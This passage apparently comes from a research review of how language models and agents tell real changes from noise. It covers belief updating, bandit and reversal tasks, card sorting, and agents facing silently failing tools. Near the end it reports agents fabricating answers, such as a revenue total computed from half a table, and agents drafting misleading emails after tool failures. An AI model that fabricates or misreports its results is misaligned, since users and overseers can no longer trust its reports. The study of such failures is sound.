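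| Next numbers | Estimated mean, running average | Estimated mean, detector |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 310 | 301 |
| 700 | 340 | about 650 |
| 700, then 700 | 376 | about 700 |
| 700, then 300 | 336 | about 320 |

The running average always moves a tenth of the way to the new number, so from 300, a 700 shifts it four times as far as a 400 does. The detector barely moves after a 400 and moves most of the way to a 700, but it goes most of the way back if the next number is 300. A detector that allowed for outliers would move far only after a second 700. No fixed discount factor can produce either pattern, because any factor that matches the response to 700 gives the wrong response to 400.

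The experiment could also compare short and long stable stretches. A 400 should raise the detector's estimate by about 2 after 50 stable numbers and hardly at all after 1,000, while the running average rises by 10 in both cases. Another comparison could vary how often the mean had changed earlier on while keeping the last 100 numbers identical. The running average's forecast would be virtually the same in both versions, because those 100 numbers carry more than 99.99% of its weight. A model that had learned the hazard rate from the earlier part would respond faster to a new jump if changes had been common. Matched sequences without a jump, some containing isolated outliers, would provide the false alarm rate that all the existing jump studies lack.

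Even a model that passed these tests might represent a change without being able to report it. The experimenters could look for internal activity that tracks the detector's probability of a change, then alter that activity, as Balcells and colleagues did, to see whether the model stops relying on the old numbers. They should also ask the model whether the source has changed, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect its forecasts. Its answer may be poor even if its forecasts are good. *TSQueryBench* (2026) asked several language models to explain series of numbers, and all of them failed almost completely when the volatility had shifted. When the mean had shifted, their scores depended heavily on how they formatted the answer.

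## Do language models react to noise as if something had changed?

Forecasting tests that include a real jump reward a model for reacting strongly. But when the underlying process never changes, a large shift in belief after one result is usually an error. Researchers have studied how language models respond in such settings, including chemistry experiments, repeated gambles and quiz questions.

### When a change of mind is predictable

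Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) search for the best combination of ingredients or conditions. One task was a chemical reaction with 1,728 possible combinations of base, solvent, concentration, temperature and ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst). The model chose five combinations per round for ten rounds. The results came from tables of real experiments, so a given combination always gave the same result. The difficulty was interpreting the results, because a good one might be due to the ligand or to the solvent used with it.

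The researchers measured the models' beliefs in two ways. They had GPT-5-mini read each model's written reasoning and estimate how likely the model thought each option, such as a particular ligand, was to be part of the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the models' actions by counting how often each option appeared in the proposed batch. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76.

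They then tested whether earlier beliefs predicted the direction of the next update. A rational agent's beliefs can move a long way, but the agent shouldn't be able to tell in advance which way they will move. If it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. So its current belief b_t should equal the average of its possible next beliefs:

E[b_{t+1} | everything known at step t] = b_t.

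A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

Suppose the address tool is either healthy throughout a job, failing one time in ten, or broken throughout, failing half the time. The agent starts with a 20% belief that it is broken. The next call then has an 18% chance of failing. By Bayes' rule, a failure should raise the belief to 56% and a success should lower it to 12%, and the average of these, weighted by their chances, is 20% again. An agent that counts every result twice moves too far:

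| Result of the call | Correct belief that the tool is broken | Overreacting agent's belief | Its average belief one call later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 56% | 86% | 77% |
| Success | 12% | 7% | 12% |

An overreacting agent's high beliefs tend to fall and its low beliefs tend to rise, so an observer could predict its next update. An underreacting agent's beliefs tend to keep moving in the same direction.

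All five models showed the pattern of overreaction in every version of the prompt. Replacing the chemicals with unrelated labels, such as names of cars and birds, made little difference. The models' beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones. A related test, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, also indicated overreaction.

Measurement error can produce the same pattern. If GPT-5-mini overestimates a model's belief in one round, that belief will probably appear to fall in the next. Akke and colleagues showed that such errors made even a simulated ideal learner seem to overreact. After they corrected for this, the ideal learner scored close to zero, but the language models still overreacted. The correction assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, which may not hold if GPT-5-mini repeatedly misreads a model in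 the same way.

The test also can't fully separate overreaction from initial overconfidence. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its first guesses but only half of them are right. Its confidence in them will then fall on average, even if it responds correctly to every result. Akke and colleagues found overconfidence but couldn't tell whether it came from the models or from GPT-5-mini. The large first update may therefore partly reflect overconfident first guesses rather than too much weight on new data.

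### Seeing connections in coincidences

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. In one, participants read 26 statements about members of one animal group and 13 about members of another, then said which group they would rather choose a teammate from. In both groups, 69% of the statements described good behaviour. Another task used the same design with good and bad news about two companies. In the third, participants read two stories about suggestive coincidences and rated how connected the events were, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one story, a colleague and the boss exchange a burst of emails just before the boss turns the participant down for promotion.

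| | Chose the smaller animal group | Chose the company with less news | Average connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |

Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.2 was close to people on the company task but gave much higher connection ratings than GPT-3.5. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed but did not close the average gap with people, which fell from 31 to 20 percentage points on the animal task and from 9 to 6 on the company task. It also lowered the models' average connection rating from 24% to 11% above people's.

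The two choice tasks are weak evidence of an illusion, because choosing the larger group can be rational. If a reader starts out thinking every rate of good behaviour is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives an estimated rate of 68% for the larger group and 67% for the smaller one. A perfect reasoner who wanted a well-behaved teammate would therefore always pick the larger group. When Mai and colleagues gave the larger group a slightly lower share of good behaviour (16 of 24 statements against 9 of 13), all four models tested still favoured it. This can also be rational, because a reader who expects most groups to be about half good should move further from that expectation after reading more statements.

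The connection ratings are harder to defend. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and 6.98 when records proved one. For the ambiguous stories it was 6.24, much closer to the rating for proof than to "uncertain". An agent that reasoned this way could be almost certain that a software update had broken its tool just because two calls failed soon afterwards.

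### Following the last result

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the participants saw the payoffs of both options. The payoffs varied at random, but their probabilities never changed.

The researchers compared the choices with the rule of picking whichever option paid more last time. Averaged across four tasks, this rule matched 67% of people's choices and between 78% and 91% of the language models' choices, depending on the model and on how it received the history. Following the rule means ignoring all earlier results, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, lower than any of the factors fitted to models' coin forecasts.

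In each round of one task, either option A returned 6 and B returned nothing, or B returned 9 and A returned nothing, with equal probability. Always choosing B earns an average of 4.5 per round, while following the last winner earns 3.75. When the past results appeared as an ordinary conversation, both models followed the last winner every time. Including a full list of past results in each prompt reduced this to 87% or 88%, although the list made it easy to calculate that B was better.

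People had a different habit, known as "surprise triggers change". In another task, option B usually lost 1 but won 10 one time in ten. People who had just chosen B switched away from it 67% of the time after winning 10, compared with 48% after losing 1. The models also reacted to the surprise, but by choosing the option that had just won, and the effect had almost disappeared a round later. So the lack of the human habit doesn't mean the models were better at ignoring noise.

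Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that the models may not react to noise as if something had changed because they have no expectations to be surprised by. That seems doubtful, since language models form measurable forecasts of coin flips and numbers. The models may instead make poor use of their forecasts when they choose. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

### Giving in to criticism while defending an answer

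Language models often abandon a correct answer when someone disagrees, but they can also defend a wrong one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured both tendencies in one experiment. They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told it the answer and accuracy of another language model, which they had invented so that they could set both. In half the conditions, the model being tested could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

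The adviser's stated accuracy determines how far the model's confidence should move. If the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. When Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. The 2.58 figure comes from ratios calculated on individual questions, so questions where the correct update was tiny could have inflated it. But the model's final confidence was also 30 percentage points too low on average, which doesn't depend on the ratios.

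The clearest overreaction was to an adviser with 50% accuracy. On a two-choice question, that is no better than chance, so an ideal observer would ignore the advice. Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on the model. With no advice, the model was 21 points too confident when it could see its first answer, and it never changed that answer. When advice opposed the first answer, the model switched 39% of the time if it could see that answer and 85% if it couldn't. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model.

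Both tendencies can operate at once because one depends on seeing the earlier answer and the other on receiving opposing advice. When the answer was visible, the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it and found that opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had. In the example above, confidence should fall by 17 points, from 80% to 63%. Doubling that drop lowers confidence to 46%, and the 21-point boost raises it to 67%, which is close to correct only because two large errors nearly cancel out.

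An agent's context usually shows its earlier choices as its own. The agent might therefore stick with a tool it selected as long as no message criticizes that choice, then abandon the tool after a single critical message. Seeing its own choices could also contribute to perseveration, in which an agent continues with a choice after feedback shows that it no longer works.

GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B showed both tendencies. The researchers also found the preference for a visible answer in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but couldn't measure that model's confidence. Disagreement from an adviser also differs from a surprising measurement. Training that rewards deference to users could make a model give in to criticism without making it overreact to a failed tool call.

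### Cases where updates are close to correct

In other experiments, models updated much better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told models that a series of numbers came from a "stable random process" and asked for forecasts. In this process, part of each deviation from the average carries over to the next step. If the average is 100, the latest number is 120 and a fifth of the deviation carries over, the best forecast is 104. Smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, overestimated how much would carry over, so they overreacted to the latest number. The estimates of larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were close to the true value.

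Some other favourable results are weaker evidence about overreaction than they seem, because they rely on correlation, which ignores scale. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports moderate correlations between large models' beliefs and the Bayesian answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports approximately Bayesian updates that get worse over long interactions, and it also measures them by correlation. An agent's updates could all be twice as large as they should be and still correlate perfectly with the correct ones.

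In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude reported beliefs that broadly matched Bayes' rule, given their own starting assumptions. But at least 95% of the likelihood ratios implied by those assumptions were infinite, because the models treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. In those cases Bayes' rule requires certainty whatever the starting belief, so the test is much easier than judging whether a few failed calls reflect a real change.

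### When a strong reaction is reasonable

Horowitz and Plonsky told participants that there would be many trials, but not that the payoffs would stay the same. A participant who suspected that they might change had good reason to favour recent results. In the task where A paid 6 or B paid 9, choosing A after it had just won makes sense if A is more than 60% likely to win again. But the last winner repeated only about half the time, which a learner without strong expectations would usually discover within a few dozen rounds. Not being told that the payoffs were stable could therefore justify following the last result at first, but not for all 100 rounds.

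Language models can react to noise even when they are told that the process is stable. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion weights decided how much stock to order over 15 rounds. The prompt said that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit cost 3 and sold for 12, so the best order was about 225 regardless of earlier demand. But the models adjusted their orders towards recent demand, and did so more than people had in earlier experiments.

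Some of this apparent chasing could be random variation. Liu and colleagues counted an order as chasing demand if it moved in the direction of the previous round's demand. An order that is unusually high by chance will often exceed demand, and the next order will usually be lower, which counts as chasing even if the model ignores demand.

A better experiment would give a model the same record in two separate prompts, telling it in one that the process never changes and in the other how likely a change is at each step (the hazard rate). A model that distinguished change from noise would react less to a surprise under the first prompt. If it reacted just as strongly under both, uncertainty about whether the process was stable couldn't explain its overreaction.

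## Do language models keep choosing what used to pay?

A model that overreacts to noise can still be slow to give up an option that has really got worse. Researchers test this with bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown payoffs and, in the standard version, sees only the payoff of the option it chose. An agent that must choose between its usual tool and a backup each time it looks up an address faces a bandit problem. Regret is how much less the player earns than it would have earned by always choosing the best current option.

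### Why acting makes changes harder to see

CUSUM and the other detectors receive every observation regardless of their output, but in a bandit problem, the player's choices determine what it observes. The player will see failures if the option it is using gets worse, but it can't see that an abandoned option has improved until it tries that option again.

Suppose the address tool breaks and works only half the time, so the agent switches to a backup that works 60% of the time. The provider then repairs the address tool, which works 90% of the time again. An agent that never retries the tool will keep using the backup. By the log γ / D estimate, with one false alarm per 1,000 observations, detecting the recovery takes about 19 calls to the repaired tool. An agent that retries the tool once every 100 lookups needs about 1,900 lookups to make those calls, and over 500 more of those lookups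 fail than if it had switched back at once. Retrying sooner after each success could shorten the wait.

Retrying too often also has a cost, because a tool that is still broken fails more often than the backup. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a limit on how well any player can balance the two. They compared two versions of a game with T choices. In the stable version, the same option is best throughout. In the changed version, an inferior option becomes the best one for a single stretch that starts at a random time. If a player's average regret is R_stable in the first version and R_changed in the second, then

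R_changed ≥ C × T / R_stable.

C depends on the payoffs. It is larger when the improvement is worth more, when trying the inferior option sacrifices more reward, and when the improvement is harder to recognise. The value of C in the paper is at least twice what its proof supports, but this doesn't affect how the bound grows with T. The proof divides the game into equal stretches. A player that rarely tries the inferior option will try it only a few times in a typical stretch, so it will probably miss an improvement that lasts only for that stretch.

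The bound implies that regret is at least √(CT) in one version or the other. To keep regret near that level in both, an agent has to increase its re-checks roughly with the square root of the number of choices, T, so a job four times as long needs about twice as many. Standard methods for stable bandits re-check much less. The best-known, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each option a bonus for uncertainty and tries an inferior option only about log T times. Its regret after a change can therefore grow almost in proportion to T. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the agent has to use a constant share of its choices for re-checks.

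Garivier and Moulines also simulated a game of 10,000 rounds. One option gave a reward 50% of the time throughout. Another gave a reward 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the rate was 90%. UCB found the improvement quickly because its estimate for that option was still uncertain. After the rate fell back to 40%, UCB took a very long time to return to the first option, even though it recorded the failures, because it weights all past results equally. After 2,000 results that average 0.9, it takes another 8,000 that average 0.4 to bring the overall average down to 0.5. Versions of UCB that gave older results less weight, or used only a window of recent results, recovered much faster.

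### When the better option becomes the worse one

In a reversal learning task, one of two options gives a reward more often until the reward rates swap without warning. The player is usually choosing the option that gets worse, so it sees the change without having to explore. The task therefore mainly tests how quickly the player stops relying on old evidence.

In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, including the early reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. One option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 20 of the 40 choices. The lowest-scoring models, all below 50 out of 100, kept choosing the option that had been better before the swap. Most models repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss.

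That habit adapts quickly to a reversal but abandons the better option after every chance failure. At these odds, it picks the better option 80% of the time and wins 68% of the time, while a player that always picks the better option wins 80% of the time. The benchmark doesn't penalise this, because its score compares the share of recent choices with the payoff probabilities. A player that always picked the better option would score slightly lower.

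In another task, one option always gave a reward and the other never did, and they swapped after every block of two choices, for 20 blocks. A player that spotted this pattern could have won almost every time, but no model recognised it, and all of them were still making errors at the end. Switching after each loss gets the first choice in every block wrong and the second one right, which is no better than guessing.

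Each reversal was easy to detect here, because a single loss proved that the payoffs had swapped. But the models failed to learn when the next reversal would come. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks that did learn fixed schedules, but the networks' training data included many sequences with the same schedule. An agent whose tool went down for maintenance every night, for example, would need to learn that pattern from its context.

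A model can also predict other players' choices well without adapting itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on people's choices in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice in a reversal task better than the original Llama did. But when Centaur made its own choices, it responded only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama reversed more clearly. Predicting that a player will repeat its last choice is usually right, even for a player that adapts well, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model can adapt.

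### Card sorting

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The player learns only whether each match was right, and the rule changes without notice. Psychologists use the test to measure perseveration.

*Reflection-Bench* includes a text version in which the rule changes every 12 cards. The models' average accuracy was:

| Cards | Rule | Correct matches |
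|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80% |
| 13–24 | Colour | 44% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26% |
| 37–48 | Shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | Colour | 47% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45% |

Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so the models learned almost nothing about the number rule in its first block. The researchers found that the models kept returning to shape, whatever the current rule. Shape was always the first rule, so the test can't show whether the models kept using the first rule that had worked or favoured shape from the start. The rule also changed on schedule even if a model hadn't learned it, so a model might never have learned to sort by colour before it was supposed to stop.

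Most models did far better in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row, and the instructions said that it could change but not when. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more correct matches than people and came close to an ideal strategy. DeepSeek-R1 did only as well as people.

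The four better models made mostly perseverative errors, meaning that they applied the old rule after it had changed. People and DeepSeek-R1 made mostly other errors. An ideal player would also make mostly perseverative errors, so this pattern doesn't show that the better models were rigid. An ideal player can't know about a silent change until the old rule fails, so it makes one perseverative error at each change. It then has to guess between the two remaining rules and is wrong half the time, which gives about two perseverative errors for every error of another kind. DeepSeek-R1's errors looked more like people's because it made more mistakes of other kinds, not because it detected changes faster.

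A better measure would leave out the unavoidable first error. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) does this by counting how often a model returns to a rule that feedback since the last change has already shown to be wrong. It also varies whether the first card after a change is ambiguous, meaning that the old and new rules lead to the same match. On an ambiguous card, following the old rule still gives a correct answer, so the player can't detect the change until the next card.

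### Four options that drift

Exploration matters more when several options change at once. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a task with four options whose average payoffs drifted independently over 300 rounds. It compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with 31 people who had done the same task in an earlier experiment.

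People had the lowest regret. Letting the models reason before choosing reduced their regret substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to people. To find out how the players explored, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula in which the probability of choosing option k is proportional to

exp(β × [Q_k + φ × S_k + ρ × repeat_k]).

Q_k is the estimated payoff of option k, and S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate. The last term, repeat_k, is 1 if the player chose option k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A lower β means more random choices. A positive φ means the player seeks out uncertain options, which researchers call directed exploration, and a positive ρ means it tends to repeat its previous choice.

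People sought out uncertain options, but the models' φ stayed low and was often negative. Reasoning raised φ in most models but never produced effective directed exploration. When payoffs drift, the most uncertain options are those the player hasn't tried for a long time, so a player with a negative φ avoids the options most likely to have changed since it last tried them. The models instead explored more at random, which sometimes reveals a change but wastes choices on options already found to be poor.

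People also had a clear tendency to repeat their previous choice, while the models showed no consistent tendency to do so. A player can therefore repeat choices and still track change well, as long as they also check the right alternatives from time to time.

### Models that hardly re-check

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two options 100 times per run, with 200 runs for each condition. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one in 95% to 98% of rounds at the least random setting. After a loss, Gemini switched options 1% of the time, DeepSeek 2% and GPT-4.1 10%.

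When both options gave a reward 25% of the time, the models still chose the same option in 80 or more of the 100 rounds in at least 90% of runs. This didn't reduce their expected reward, since the options were equally good, but it shows how easily early luck or the order of the options could fix a preference.

The payoffs never changed in this study, so it can't show that the models fail to detect changes. The models rarely tried the option that paid off 25% of the time, which is nearly the best strategy if that option never improves. But the same habit would make them slower to notice if the payoffs did change.

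We can estimate how long the delay might be from the learning rule that Wang and colleagues fitted to the models' choices. The rule keeps a running average of each option's payoffs and updates it only when the model chooses that option. The fitted learning rates were between 0.17 and 0.33 when the payoffs differed, and between 0.09 and 0.22 when they were equal. Wang and colleagues call these rates low, but at a rate of 0.17 an estimate moves halfway to a new payoff rate in about four choices, and at 0.33 in less than two. If the favourite option got worse, the models' estimates of it would therefore fall quickly.

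Most of the delay would come from how the models choose. Suppose a model has never tried the other option, so its estimate for that option is still at the starting value of 0. If the favourite's payoff rate falls from 75% to 25%, the model's estimate for the favourite falls to about 0.25, which is still higher than 0. A model that always picks the option with the higher estimate would never switch, even if the other option now paid off 75% of the time.

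The fitted determinism of the choices, β in the formula for the drifting task, was close to 5 in almost every condition. At that level, the model would still try the other option about 22% of the time once its estimate of the favourite had fallen to 0.25. But 5 was the highest value the analysis allowed, so the models may be more rigid than this value implies. The analysis also had no separate term for repeating the previous choice, so the high β may reflect a simple habit of repetition rather than strong reliance on the estimates.

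Differences in feedback may explain why these models rarely switched, while those tested by Horowitz and Plonsky tended to switch to whichever option had just paid more. Horowitz and Plonsky's models saw the payoffs of both options after every choice, so they could see when the option they hadn't chosen paid more. The models in the rigidity study saw only the results of their own choices. The same tendency to follow visible payoffs could therefore cause constant switching in one study and almost none in the other, although the two studies also used different models and prompts.

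### When a belief does not reach the choice

An agent that keeps calling a broken tool may have noticed the problem without acting on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examines such gaps between belief and action in three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The models played games that depended on hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy or cards.

The researchers trained simple readouts to recover the hidden information from the models' internal activity. In four of five tests, these readouts were more accurate than the models' own statements. The researchers calculated that taking the best action given the decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games, so inaccurate beliefs explain only part of the models' poor play.

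A readout can extract information that the model doesn't use. In the games with a fixed opponent strategy, a readout trained directly on the recorded moves did almost as well as the internal readout, which may therefore have just been counting moves. But when the researchers wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models still didn't play consistently better. This is more direct evidence of a gap between belief and action, because the models had the information in plain text.

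The opponents' strategies didn't change during a game, so nobody has yet shown that this gap causes models to keep choosing the old option after a reversal. Researchers could test this by stopping a reversal task a few rounds after the reversal and asking a separate copy of the model which option is now better. If the copy named the new option while the original kept choosing the old one, the model would be failing to act on its belief. If both preferred the old option, the model would need to weigh its evidence differently or gather more of it.

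### Do the results still hold for newer models?

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports the most recent reversal test with results for commercial models. It tested people, open models and four commercial models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. Players learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. All four correct answers then flipped at once, without warning. A player that understood that the answers flip together could change all its answers after one error, including those for words it hadn't yet seen since the change.

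In the sessions that Zeng and Wang selected for above-chance accuracy on the second word after the flip, accuracy fell to almost zero on the first word, then rose to about 80% for models and over 90% for people on the second. The selection inflates the second-word figures, so the share of sessions that passed is more informative. That share was lower for models than for people, higher for commercial models than for open ones, and higher for larger open models than for smaller ones. However, the four commercial models had only 27 sessions combined. Because the task had no noise (correct answers were always rewarded and wrong ones never were), it tested how far a model generalises from one clear error, not whether it can tell a change from bad luck.

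Some newer models can revise a whole set of answers after one failure, so the failures in *Reflection-Bench* apply to models from 2024 and early 2025, not to language models in general. No published study seems to have repeated that benchmark's two-step reversal or the drifting four-option task with the leading reasoning models of late 2026. Those models would probably find the two-step pattern easily if asked to look for one, but it is unknown whether they would keep re-checking an abandoned option while doing other work. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) applies the logic of card sorting to agents that choose among tools, which is closer to that situation.

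## Do agents notice when a tool silently stops being reliable?

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye Ziwei adapted card sorting to test what agents do when the tools they rely on stop working and equivalent ones start working, without notice.

### How the set-shifting test works

The agents worked as scheduling assistants. In each turn, a user asked for a meeting time and a draft email. The agent had three groups of five tools for finding a free slot. All 15 took the same inputs and returned results in the same format, and their names and descriptions didn't indicate which would work. At any moment, all the tools in one group worked, and those in the other two returned only a failure message.

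Group A worked for the first 15 turns, and group B worked from turn 16 to turn 40. Ye then split each run into three copies that continued from the same saved history. In one copy, A started working again (a reversal). In another, C worked for the first time (a novel target). In the third, B kept working, as a control. The first two copies split again in the same way after turn 65 and ended at turn 90. Each model did 16 runs.

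The main measures are:

- Target share: the fraction of calls to the three groups that go to the working group.
- Off-target rate: the fraction of turns in which the agent calls no tool from the working group.
- Task completion: the fraction of turns in which the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the required supporting tools (such as a time-zone checker) and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the email.
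- Set-shifting accuracy: the target shares from each period after a change, multiplied together. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of two periods scores 0.25.

### Finding a working tool without tracking it

The table shows how the models did in turns 41 to 65.

| Model | Completion, B still works | Completion, A works again | Completion, C works for the first time | Off-target rate, C works for the first time |
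|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 coped best with the move to C, but only a quarter of its calls to the three groups went to C. In about half of the turns, it called all three groups. It wasted fewer calls when nothing changed, but even then only 52% of its calls went to B, which had been working since turn 16.

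High completion therefore doesn't show that an agent noticed the change. An agent could complete every turn without remembering recent failures if it always started with A, because A worked first, and then tried B and C until something succeeded. Its target share would be 1 when A works, 1/2 when B works and 1/3 when C works. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six runs, came close to this pattern, with a share of 0.45 for B just before the change, 0.34 for C and 0.97 after A returned. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern in a second harness, but not in the main runs, where its share after A returned was 0.52. The shares don't show the order of the calls, so only the logs could confirm that Opus was searching this way.

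MiMo's 99% completion after A returned has a similar explanation. In one run, 25 turns after A had stopped working, MiMo was still calling A twice and B once in a typical turn. An agent that keeps calling A this way can complete tasks once A works again without noticing that it has returned.

Other models settled on one group and stayed with it. Just before turn 41, DeepSeek was sending at least 80% of its calls to B in 12 of its 16 runs, and Gemini in 10. In the turns when these runs missed C, DeepSeek went back to B 100% of the time and Gemini 93%, which is perseveration. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures came from not having learned which group worked.

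Two transcripts show that agents can register failures without concluding that a tool has changed. In one, DeepSeek kept using A long after it had stopped working. At turn 41, it wrote "All failed" in its reasoning. It then drafted the email using an afternoon time from the time-zone tool, although the user had asked for a morning meeting. In the other, MiMo took the failures to mean that no morning slots were free and drafted an email saying so, without trying group C.

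Clearer error messages, which reported that failed tools were temporarily unavailable, hardly changed set-shifting accuracy in a small check (five runs for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek). Tool descriptions had a larger effect. In a cloud-storage version with five groups of tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one per turn when the descriptions presented them as competing providers.

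### Would "switch after a failure" work with a noisy tool?

Ye also tested adding an instruction for the agent to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently, switch to another group as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn.

| Model | Accuracy, default prompt | Accuracy, added instruction | Off-target rate when C starts working, default | Off-target rate when C starts working, added instruction |
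|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The rise in GPT-5.5's accuracy score overstates how much better it became at handling changes, because the score penalises every call to a second group and the instruction told the agent not to make such calls. The off-target rates are a fairer measure, and they also improved for the two stronger models. At turn 41 of one DeepSeek run with the instruction, the agent tried B, A and C, found that C worked, and used only C from then on.

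This policy was close to ideal in the test because there was no noise. Whether a call succeeded depended only on whether the agent had chosen a working tool, so a single failure proved that it was using the wrong group. CUSUM would also need only one observation here.

The same policy would do badly if the working tools sometimes failed by chance. Suppose they fail 10% of the time, while the other two groups still always fail. An agent that switches after every failure leaves the working group after ten calls on average, then makes two failed calls to the other groups before it returns. Three of every 12 calls fail, or 25%, compared with 10% if it had stayed. If it switched only after two failures in a row, it would leave the working group once every 110 calls on average, and about 13% of its calls would fail. After a real change, however, it would make one more failed call for each broken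 group it had to rule out.

The test therefore shows whether agents abandon a tool that has clearly stopped working, but not whether they can tell a broken tool from a working one that failed by chance. Ye suggests making the tools' reliability random in future work.

### Temporary and lasting faults

Two studies from late 2026 include both temporary and lasting faults. One of them, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), gave agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six kinds lasted, including denied permissions, missing files and truncated results. Every task had another route to the right answer.

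Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the outcomes were:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

A fabricated answer here is a wrong or unsupported result stated as fact. In one run, the agent received only half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

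How often agents fabricated answers depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. They fabricated answers in 38% of runs in which a tool was set to return incomplete data, but in only 15% of runs with denied permissions, most of which ended with the agent honestly reporting failure. To test whether the content of the response caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, and in 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

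The other study, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), based its mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public software projects. These projects provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 91% of the classified faults were permanent, 8% were intermittent, and under 1% were temporary. Real tools probably have a larger share of brief faults, because people are less likely to report a problem that fixes itself.

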